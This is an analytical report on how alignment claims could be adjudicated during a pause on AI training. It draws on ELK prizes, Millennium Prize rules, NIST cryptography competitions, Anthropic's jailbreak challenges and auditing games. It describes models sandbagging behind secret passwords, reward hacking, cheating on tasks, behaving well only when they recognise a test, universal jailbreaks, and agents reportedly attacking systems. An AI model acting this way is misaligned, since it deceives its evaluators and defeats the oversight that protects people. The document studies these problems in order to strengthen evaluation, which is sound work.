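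California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the first by a state over the attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, which carries a Reuters report. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to develop and test its models safely. He also wants financial penalties, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI says it investigated the attack openly, commissioned an independent report and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

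The case also shows the limits of a demand for information. Bonta served a subpoena in September. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Fifteen states had also jointly demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Apollo and Transluce have no power to compel answers, but in a lawsuit a judge can order OpenAI to produce the documents and punish it for refusing, and lawyers can question engineers under oath.

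Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that its experimental sessions ran under strict controls and constant oversight. A court is well suited to judging a statement like that because it can compare the statement with the logs. It could rule either way without settling whether the models were aligned. OpenAI could lose because its test environment was easy to escape, or win because its statements were vague enough to be true.

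If Bonta wins, the judge may have to decide what counts as safe testing. The judge could ask experts for help, but they would disagree in court as they do outside it. The suit also came four months after the attack, and a final ruling could take years, which would be far too late to prevent a loss of control.

### Why another country might not believe the verdict

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments can regulate only within their own borders, while the race is global. If an American institute accepted Larkfield's claim during an international pause, China would have to decide whether to let Larkfield resume, knowing that the institute's government wants American companies to lead.

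Suppose an honest institute accepts 80 per cent of methods that work and 5 per cent of those that don't, while a politically controlled one accepts every claim from its own country's companies. If China initially thinks Larkfield's method has a 50 per cent chance of working and is certain the institute is honest, an acceptance should raise its confidence in the method to 94 per cent. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the institute is politically controlled, the same acceptance should raise its confidence only to about 67 per cent. A rejection is equally convincing in both cases, because in this example only an honest institute rejects claims from its own country's companies.

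So it would help if the rival country's institute also tested the claim. If Chinese testers accept an American method, few people will suspect them of doing Larkfield a favour. But they might reject a good method to keep a competitor stopped, so they should have to name the test it failed and let an institute from a third country repeat that test. This is similar to giving a sceptic on an expert panel a temporary veto.

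For joint testing, all the testers would need to work on the same model. Larkfield could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the model), and each team could check it before starting. Each institute would bring its own secret tasks and receive the complete logs for all of them. The institutes would also have to agree beforehand on the wording of the claim and what counts as cheating.

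Access is harder to arrange, because Larkfield won't send its model to Beijing and the United States probably wouldn't let it. Foreign testers could work on Larkfield's premises and leave with only the results, which might be enough to check a claim about how often a model cheats. Checking a claim about the model's internals or training would take more than that, and the additional evidence would also show a rival how to build a better model, so the countries may need testers from a state that builds no frontier models.

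Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open even their missile sites to each other's inspectors. But alignment can't be checked by counting, as missiles could be. Existing cooperation on AI is much more modest. CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and testing. In November 2024 institutes from ten members, not including China, formed an international network, which began by testing an open model together.

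Mutual recognition goes further than joint testing, because each state accepts the other's verdict without repeating the work. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about thirty governments accept one another's security certificates for computer products, though mostly at the lower levels of scrutiny and with exceptions allowed for national security. Aviation regulators also sometimes reach separate decisions about the same aircraft. States in a pause would probably set similar limits, accepting each other's verdicts on narrow claims about weaker models but insisting on joint tests for the strongest.

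Even limited recognition would require each state to inspect how the other's institute appoints its judges and handles evidence, and to observe some of its cases. The agreement would also need a common expiry date for verdicts and a rule for suspending recognition if a government replaces the institute's head or stops it from publishing. Under that rule, other states could have suspended recognition of CAISI's verdicts in April 2026 and again in June.

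## Prize committees

Prize organisers can't demand a developer's logs or stop a training run. But they have to announce the problem, the standard and the judge before anyone submits a solution, because few people would spend years competing on unknown terms. OpenAI and Microsoft announced their AGI panel without announcing these terms, and the states behind a treaty council would have to announce them for every problem on its list.

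The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, announced seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. According to the institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, it set aside $1 million for each with no time limit, and its advisory board chose the problems after consulting other leading mathematicians. Each problem has an official description, so mathematicians could argue about the wording before anyone had a solution to defend. A paper that answers a closely related question can't win. Alignment researchers have also offered prizes, but for problems that nobody can yet describe as exactly.

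### Paying for ideas that fail

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal, roughly, as getting models to answer honestly when a question has an unambiguous answer and the model knows it.

ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may have detected the theft, but people see only the picture. If they reward answers that look right to them, a model that reports what it knows gets the same reward in training as one that reports what a person watching the screen would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* notes that the AI then has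 no reason to prefer telling the truth.

ARC judged each proposed training strategy by looking for a counterexample, meaning a case, however unlikely, in which a model trained that way would give clearly bad answers despite having the information to answer correctly. For example, an entrant might suggest penalising slow answers, on the theory that making up an answer takes longer than giving the true one. ARC could reply that a model might represent the world in concepts so foreign to ours that translating them takes longer than guessing what a person would believe. The strategy would then fail the worst-case standard even if no such model exists. ARC acknowledged that these cases may or may not come up in practice.

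Judging proposals by looking for counterexamples needs no laboratory, and it tends to err by rejecting sound proposals. But a judge who finds no counterexample may simply have missed one. If all 197 proposals that ARC received had been flawed, and it had a 95 per cent chance of spotting the flaw in each, about ten would still have passed.

In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It would have paid another $15,000 for proposals from Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. By the end of the contest, ARC had awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

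ARC paid this money although ELK was still unsolved. It wanted new ideas, so an entry could win by getting past ARC's existing counterexamples, even if ARC then thought of another. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two rough ideas that ARC thought those counterexamples covered, and asked ARC why they didn't qualify. The entrant could argue the point because the counterexamples were public and served as a written standard, even though nobody had defined what it means for a model to know something.

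The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards, who announced their winners in 2023, asked for work on two other open problems, goal misgeneralisation (as with the game-playing agent and the coin) and the shutdown problem. The shutdown problem is to design a capable agent that neither stops people from switching it off nor manipulates them into doing so. One winner, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, proved theorems about which preferences would lead an agent to interfere with its off switch. He suggested training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. A mathematician could referee the theorems, but only experiments can show whether the training would have this effect on a real model. Work on goal misgeneralisation is also almost entirely experimental.

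Researchers still treat all three problems as open. ARC moved on to a more basic mathematical question that it called central to its approach to ELK. It asked how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent until someone finds a connection between them. The practical need for solutions has grown, as GPT-5.6 Sol's notes about hiding errors showed.

### Two years of waiting

The Clay Mathematics Institute pays its Millennium Prizes only for complete solutions. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. Clay may relax this condition if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. The solution must then withstand at least two years of rigorous examination and gain general acceptance among mathematicians around the world. To judge acceptance,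 Clay may consider independent articles and books about the solution, conferences that discuss it and awards that recognise it.

Clay decides whether to look closely only after that. If it does, it appoints a special advisory committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and decides after the committee reports. If Clay concludes that it can't decide, it may award nothing and reconsider after another two years if new information comes to light. The process can take much longer than the minimum. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and Clay awarded him the prize in 2010.

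Clay can be this cautious because a false rejection does little harm. One deserving mathematician goes without $1 million, but everyone can still use the theorem. During a pause, however, nobody may use a method for frontier training until the adjudicator accepts it. If Larkfield published a solution in January 2027, and journal refereeing took a year, followed by the two-year wait and six months of committee review, the verdict would come in mid-2030.

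The wait might still be worthwhile for a claim that could lead to the release of much more powerful systems. A pause in training would also remove one objection to waiting, since developers would not be replacing the models every few months. But time helps only if people can examine the evidence. Anyone with the expertise can check a published proof, but if a model stays on Larkfield's servers, two years of discussion might produce many articles and very little checking. General acceptance is also a riskier test in this field because developers employ many of the experts and may be waiting to resume training.

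An alignment adjudicator should not copy the Clay Mathematics Institute's secrecy. The institute keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years unless its boards agree to release them, and it gives claimants no explanation. It can also change the rules at its sole discretion. A developer whose claim was rejected without explanation would not know what to fix, and a foreign government could not tell whether the ruling was scientific or political.

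### A claim about moving fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem is, in essence, whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had proved that blow-up can happen. The successful group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

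Clay's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In statements A and B, the flow stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. In C and D, the flow can break down, but a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. If the proof is right, it resolves the problem as Clay wrote it but leaves open whether the flow always stays smooth without an outside force.

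On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming to prove blow-up without an outside force. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that a numerical certificate their proof depends on had not been released. Although some of the world's best mathematicians had approved the official description of the problem, a solution could satisfy it without answering a question that people had worked on for decades. Anyone who writes "reward hacking is solved" into a treaty should expect a larger gap between the wording and the problem it is meant to describe.

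Credit is also disputed. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Clay would have to consider this, because its rules call for special attention to whether a solution depends on earlier insights. A pause adjudicator could leave credit to others, because who thought of a method doesn't affect how well it works.

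OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, but Clay follows the field itself and doesn't accept direct submissions. Unless Clay relaxes its conditions, posting the paper on a company's website did not start the two-year waiting period, because papers posted there are not refereed. Even if a journal had published the paper on the day of the announcement, Clay could not consider it before September 2028.

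Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process "deliberately unhurried". By December, OpenAI's solution had still not been verified as confidently as a newer proof of another Millennium problem, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report.

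Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) note in *The Socratic PAUSE* that people were still examining the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper when OpenAI released 722 more AI-generated manuscripts at different stages of verification. If three experts each spent a week on every manuscript, the job would take 2,166 person-weeks, or about 42 years of one person's work without holidays. An alignment adjudicator could face a similar volume of claims once AI systems write safety claims. It would need an entry requirement, such as a machine-checked proof or a test result that an outsider has already reproduced, and perhaps a fee that is refunded if the claim turns out to be serious.

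### What the computer checks

When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the formal statement, the definitions and the axioms in the file. A judge still has to check that nobody has added a convenient axiom or used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a missing step, but software can do this. It is much harder to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone formalises the claim that Larkfield's model never cheats on a certain set of tasks, but mistakenly defines the set as empty. The claim is then true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it that shows nothing about the model.

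The best example of how to handle this is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, produced with Anthropic's Claude. Within a day, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the statement and the proof as correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

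According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations then ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. They worked from an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They could do this so quickly because Mathlib already contained a computer-readable statement of the hypothesis. Parties to a pause who want a proof should likewise agree on the formal statement, and invite people to attack it, before anyone has a solution.

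A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying written paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a polynomial and a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. It returned a valid proof with the right factors, which the computer accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

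Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. An adjudicator should therefore rule on the formal statement alone. The machine check does not cover an intermediate result that appears only in the paper, even if a developer later builds a safety argument on it.

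Another question is whether anyone understands the proof. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered the parts Claude worked out. The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human can reasonably claim responsibility for such a document, or even claim to understand it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute grants that its rules come from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but stands by the principles behind them, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It has not decided whether to award a prize for the Riemann proof.

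A pause adjudicator could reasonably care less about understanding than Clay does, because a true guarantee would protect people whether or not they followed the proof. Understanding would still help in deciding what to do when Larkfield changes its model. If nobody knows which assumptions the guarantee depends on, nobody can tell which changes are harmless, so the verdict should lapse whenever the model covered by the formal statement changes.

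### Which alignment claims are enough like mathematics

A claim suits this method if people can state it exactly in advance and if proving it would teach them something about the system they plan to run. Few alignment subproblems meet both conditions. Some versions of the shutdown problem meet the first, since people can prove exactly what an agent with certain preferences will do. But the proof doesn't show that a trained network has those preferences, so an adjudicator could accept it and still have to rule that the claim hasn't been shown for the model.

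Claims about the ordinary software around a model are better candidates for proof. Engineers could try to prove that the program which scores Larkfield's model never lets the model edit the tests. A proof would rule out that kind of reward hacking, provided the hardware and the formal description of the program are right. The model might still cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

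A more ambitious plan, which Finke takes from Tegmark and Omohundro, is to extract the algorithm a network has learned and then prove that the algorithm meets safety requirements. If that worked, a judge would have to confirm that the extracted algorithm behaves like the network and that the requirements capture what people mean by harm. Lean could not check either, though a judge could manage the second for a narrow requirement, such as never sending data to an address outside an approved list.

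ELK falls in between. A counterexample can refute a training strategy, as it can a conjecture, but no proof can show that a strategy works until somebody defines what it means for a model to know something. Claims that a model seldom cheats, that it keeps the right goal in a new setting or that monitors would catch its subversive reasoning depend on how trained systems behave. To assess those claims, a prize committee would have to judge experiments, and it would face the same problems with access and test awareness as other judges.

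### Winning a prize without solving the problem

ARC was right to pay for partial progress, because a prize that rewarded only a complete solution to ELK might have drawn few entries and paid nobody. But winning such a prize doesn't mean solving the problem, and people with an interest in restarting training could obscure the difference. Larkfield, for example, could truthfully advertise a prize-winning approach to reward hacking that its own judges had already shown to fail.

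Partial results can build a research record without showing that the problem is solved. If a method is safe only when all five of its steps hold, and researchers have won prizes for four of them, the resumption condition is still unmet. After several years of paying for such steps, the organisers may feel pressure to show that the money achieved something, and the easiest way would be to lower the standard for the fifth.

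Under Clay's rules, if someone finds a counterexample to one of the conjectures, but the problem survives once mathematicians reformulate it or exclude a special case, Clay may give the finder a small "non-Prize award" from outside the prize fund. The sponsors of an alignment prize could likewise have a separate committee pay for progress from a separate budget, and require every announcement to state that the subproblem remains open. That committee should also publish the flaw it found in each entry, as ARC promised to do, so that the adjudicator can check the next claimed solution for those flaws.

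## Public challenges and planted-flaw tests

A list of flaws in earlier entries only helps an adjudicator recognise mistakes that somebody has already found. A public challenge can reveal new ones. If capable, well-rewarded opponents fail to break the claimed solution, the adjudicator can accept it provisionally.

Failure to break something can be very weak evidence that it works, though. Suppose Larkfield offers $500 to anyone who can show that its training method doesn't stop cheating, leaves the offer open for a weekend, and lets its own staff decide which entries count. Probably nobody would win, whether or not the method works.

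### What to settle before anyone attacks

How much an adjudicator can learn from a failed attack depends on who may enter, how long they have, what they can win, what access they get, what counts as a break, who scores disputed entries and what the organiser publishes.

It is hard to open a challenge to everyone and also give entrants deep access to the model. Strangers bring methods that the organiser would not have thought of, but no developer will give strangers its training records, and during a pause the model may not be public. An organiser could let anyone question the model through a website and give a smaller, vetted group access to its internals.

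The reward for a public challenge has to be worth a skilled attacker's time and compete with what someone might pay to keep a successful attack quiet. A developer waiting to restart a large training run could pay far more for silence than most sponsors could pay for disclosure, so the rules should bar developers from making private deals with entrants.

Defining a break takes the most care. Larkfield claims that its model cheats on fewer than one coding task in 1,000, so a single example of cheating doesn't refute the claim. The organiser could instead ask each challenger for a program that generates ordinary coding tasks, run the model on 1,000 of them, and record a provisional break if it cheats on five or more. If the true rate were one in 1,000, this would happen by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time. But with 300 challengers, at least one would probably get a provisional break by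 chance, so the organiser has to retest every provisional break on 1,000 new tasks from the same program.

A developer could run five private challenges and announce only the one that nobody won. To prevent this, Larkfield should have to register each challenge before it opens, then publish how many people took part, roughly how long they worked, and how close the best participant came to winning.

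### Eighty-two candidates and SIKE

Cryptographers have the most experience with this way of judging. Large quantum computers, if built, could break much of the encryption in use today, so in December 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, called for replacements. It received 82 candidates and accepted 69 (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022, *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*). NIST posted the full specifications online for public review, then cut the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020.

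One of the 15 was SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It was slow but needed only small keys, and it relied on a different hard problem from every other candidate. Its designers offered cash prizes to encourage attacks. By July 2022, researchers had weakened some variants of the underlying scheme using extra information that the scheme makes public, but none of their attacks had affected SIKE itself. NIST sent it to a fourth round, commenting that it "seems promising but needs further study".

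In mid-2022, after SIKE had been in the competition for about four and a half years, researchers showed that anyone could use that same extra information to efficiently recover its secret from the public key. SIKE's designers acknowledged the break and advised people to stop using SIKE (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025, *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*). Attempts to repair it either failed or left weaknesses.

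The process worked, since NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, holding back because the scheme was still relatively new. An adjudicator who had asked in June 2022 only whether anyone had broken SIKE would have accepted it. Afterwards, NIST was also careful not to reject other methods from the same branch of mathematics just because SIKE had failed. The attacks don't apply to many of them, and one of these, SQIsign, is listed in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

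NIST also considered how well people understood why a candidate had survived. Two fourth-round candidates, BIKE and HQC, very occasionally fail to decrypt a message, and attackers can exploit these failures. One class of weak keys gave BIKE an average failure rate of at least 2⁻¹¹⁷, or about one in 10³⁵, which was too high for the security it claimed. Nobody could run enough trials to measure a rate that low, but HQC's designers could calculate an upper bound using a simplifying assumption, and their estimates had stayed stable throughout the competition. Estimates for BIKE had sometimes been wrong, and researchers were still finding attacks in the fourth round. NIST chose HQC in March 2025.

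A long record of surviving attacks can also lose some of its value. Another candidate, Classic McEliece, descends from a scheme published in 1978, and much of the confidence in it came from decades of failed attacks. Alagic and colleagues remain confident in its security but say that attackers' recent progress has somewhat weakened the case for considering it an especially cautious choice.

NIST chose fourth-round candidates that relied on different assumptions from the key-agreement method it had already selected, so one mathematical breakthrough would be less likely to defeat every standard at once. Before allowing the largest training runs, the parties to a pause could similarly require two safeguards that would fail for different reasons.

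Alignment is harder than cryptography to judge through public challenges. NIST had exact definitions of security, and anyone could check an attack on a published algorithm without special access. An algorithm also stays the same while people study it, and it can't detect whether it is being attacked or used normally.

### Two tests of Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen users' prompts and a model's answers. They are meant to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which get a model to answer nearly every dangerous question in a field, such as how to make chemical weapons. Anthropic trained the filters on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Jailbreaks are a misuse problem rather than an alignment problem, but the tests of these filters show how much the settings of a challenge matter.

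*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. It set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted only if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. The researchers' mean estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relied partly on participants' own reports, so it may be too high.

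None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five, and no person answered more than six across all their reports.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. For a pause, what should count as a successful attack depends on the harm. Someone making a weapon may need help with many steps, so a defence that blocks half of them is useful, but a model may need to subvert its controls only once to cause harm.

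The second test was open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

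Sharma and colleagues wrote the paper on these tests, though Finke credits the tests to Zou and colleagues. Finke's figures for the public test, ten test cases and several fully successful strategies within five days, also differ from Anthropic's.

| Setting | NIST's competition, as it applied to SIKE | Anthropic's invited test | Anthropic's public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could attack | Anyone | 405 invited people, about 183 active | Anyone; 339 took part |
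| Time | About four and a half years | Two months | Seven days |
| Reward | Cash prizes from SIKE's designers | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in all | $10,000 and $20,000 prizes, announced on the third day; $55,000 paid in all |
| Access | Full public specification | Conversation with the guarded model, and a description of the system | Conversation with the guarded model |
| What counted as a break | An attack that violated published security definitions | Detailed answers to all ten questions | Detailed answers to all eight questions, with one strategy for the universal prize |
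| Who judged | NIST, after public review | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Result | Broken | No complete break | Four entrants answered everything, one with a universal jailbreak |

Open entry may not be the only reason Anthropic's two results differed. The questions had also changed, and public entrants could get immediate feedback from an automated grader, whereas invited testers usually had one retry after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic points out that a real criminal would have to test an answer by following it. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the public week, although in normal use it could have watched for repeated attempts and patched weaknesses.

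Payment may also have affected the results. Anthropic's payments come to about $20 per estimated hour in the invited test and $15 in the public one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive, since Anthropic paid them as soon as they got answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's.

Scoring caused trouble in both tests. One invited tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had installed the filters, which let through some text the filters had flagged. They did not count it as a failure of the filters. That is reasonable in a paper about a method, but an adjudicator deciding whether to run the whole system should count it, because users would have received the text. The most successful reports in the invited test also relied largely on weaknesses in the scoring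 rather than in the filters.

A version of Claude graded submissions in the public test, but it refused to grade about 1 per cent of them. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26 per cent of the outcomes. It published these errors and regraded the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. This is good practice, but someone outside the company should have had the final say on disputed entries.

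The version that survived the invited test was also impractical, because it would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Larkfield could stop its model from cheating in the same way, by making it refuse every coding task. A challenge therefore needs a minimum standard of usefulness as well as a definition of a break. Anthropic then built less restrictive filters, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The invited testers hadn't attacked those filters, so their failure to break the earlier version is little evidence that the new ones are secure.

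Each new version needs a new challenge. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a successor, nobody got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions, so at least some of the attackers came from outside the company.

### What 3,000 clean trials can show

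Larkfield's critic agreed that 3,000 tasks without cheating would put the model's true cheating rate below about one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no cheating is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it is lower. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same upper limit.

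The same shortcut does not work for Anthropic's 3,000 hours, because one person's hours are not independent trials. Active testers averaged about 26 hours each, and someone who has spent 20 hours on a bad idea may well spend the next six on it too. If each of the 183 people counts as one trial, the upper limit on the share of people who could break the system rises to about 1.6 per cent. At that limit, five or six of 339 similar people would succeed, so the four complete successes in the public test were not surprising, though the people and the rules were different.

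The bound also fails when an opponent adapts. A lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 combinations, one of which opens it. Someone who tries 3,000 combinations at random has about a 74 per cent chance of never opening it. An adjudicator who then puts the failure rate for random tries below 0.1 per cent is correct. But if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a burglar needs at most 40 tries to find the combination, and anyone the burglar shares it with can then open the lock every time.

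Someone attacking an AI system learns from refusals and partial answers in much the same way. The adjudicator can't make the bound valid by collecting more random trials, because the attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Skilled people have to search for weaknesses, with at least as much feedback as a real attacker would get.

A model that recognises tests can invalidate the bound without any outside attacker. Suppose Larkfield's model cheats on 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, it has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tests without cheating. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to 74 per cent. If it did complete them without cheating, its cheating rate in real use would be a hundred times the limit the adjudicator calculated.

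Making the tests look more like ordinary work helps, but nobody can be sure how often a model still recognises them as tests. Even a very large public challenge might miss the problem, because entrants mostly find out what they can make a model do and may never see how it behaves when it believes it is unobserved.

### Hiding a flaw for the auditors to find

An adjudicator can also test the people and methods that are supposed to detect such problems. Someone trains a flaw into a model and gives the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. The adjudicator can then check the auditors' findings against the known flaw, which is impossible with an ordinary model because nobody knows what flaws it has.

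In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue whatever the scoring system in its training would reward, including behavior it rewarded by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it.

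Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the auditors' job harder by including honest models designed to look suspicious. A sandbagging model hides how capable it is, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards. A team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a secret "password", which could be as inconspicuous as the spacing of some text. The team could use the password to confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three models were honest, but one overused double negatives and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning.

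A second team, also of three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging. It could read the models' answers, question them and examine their internals, but at first it couldn't train them. To win, the auditors had to give every sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and every honest model no more than 50 per cent. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow.

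After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models and wrote that they were confident only one of the five should be deployed, but that model was a sandbagger. Detectors that looked for deception in the models' internal activity gave some useful signals, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors didn't trust the detectors enough to rely on them.

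The organisers then allowed 80 more person-hours and let the auditors train the models. Training on a single correct example sharply raised the scores of the sandbagger the auditors had missed, and they identified it. They also cleared one honest model. But they became less sure about the sandbagger they had caught earlier and so misclassified it, leaving them with two correct classifications out of five. Later analysis suggested that they would probably have caught that sandbagger with more time for training.

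That kind of training restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too. A judge who mainly wants to know a model's full ability could therefore require the training without first proving that the model was sandbagging. The training would be less useful for deciding whether a developer's method had produced an honest model.

A game like this could show an adjudicator how often auditors miss a flaw and how often they flag a clean model. Without the second figure, auditors could get a perfect score by flagging every model. But a reliable figure takes many models. For an adjudicator to be 95 per cent confident that auditors catch at least 90 per cent of flaws of a certain kind, the auditors would have to find 29 planted flaws out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent. Taylor and colleagues used one team of auditors and ten models, counting those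 in an easier practice game, and they say this is too few for any statistical guarantee.

### When nobody planted the flaw

Even auditors who found all 29 might miss a flaw that arose by accident. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to do badly, as a malicious developer might. This could make planted sandbagging harder to detect than the natural kind, because a model trained this way needn't write down any reasoning about deceiving its testers, while a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might.

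Natural flaws could also be harder to find than planted ones. A model locked with a password may recover its full ability after a little training, while one pursuing a goal might resist that training. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model, and the team that made them wasn't allowed to train them against detectors that read a model's internals. People can only plant the kinds of flaws they have thought of, so good results in the game would count for more if the auditors also found flaws that nobody had designed.

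Developers already have some models with known flaws that arose naturally. The Larkfield model that finished training with three cheats in 10,000 tasks had cheated on 400 in 10,000 halfway through, though nobody had taught it to. An adjudicator could give auditors that saved version without its history, along with versions that showed no such problem. But Larkfield could supply only the flaws it had managed to notice, so the auditors would be practising on the easier ones. The adjudicator should mix these with planted flaws from several independent teams, and keep some of those teams' methods secret so that the next group of auditors can't prepare for them.

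## Who ended earlier pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October without a public challenge, an outside panel or a regulator's approval. Two older pauses ended after much longer procedures. The US government withheld funding from some virus research between 2014 and 2017 while it worked out a policy, and aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 until they were satisfied that Boeing had fixed it. Each case shows who imposed the pause, what evidence was needed to end it, who supplied that evidence, who made the decision, and who could have objected in time.

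### Eleven days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller ones. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. The large run began on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later *Path to Astra*.

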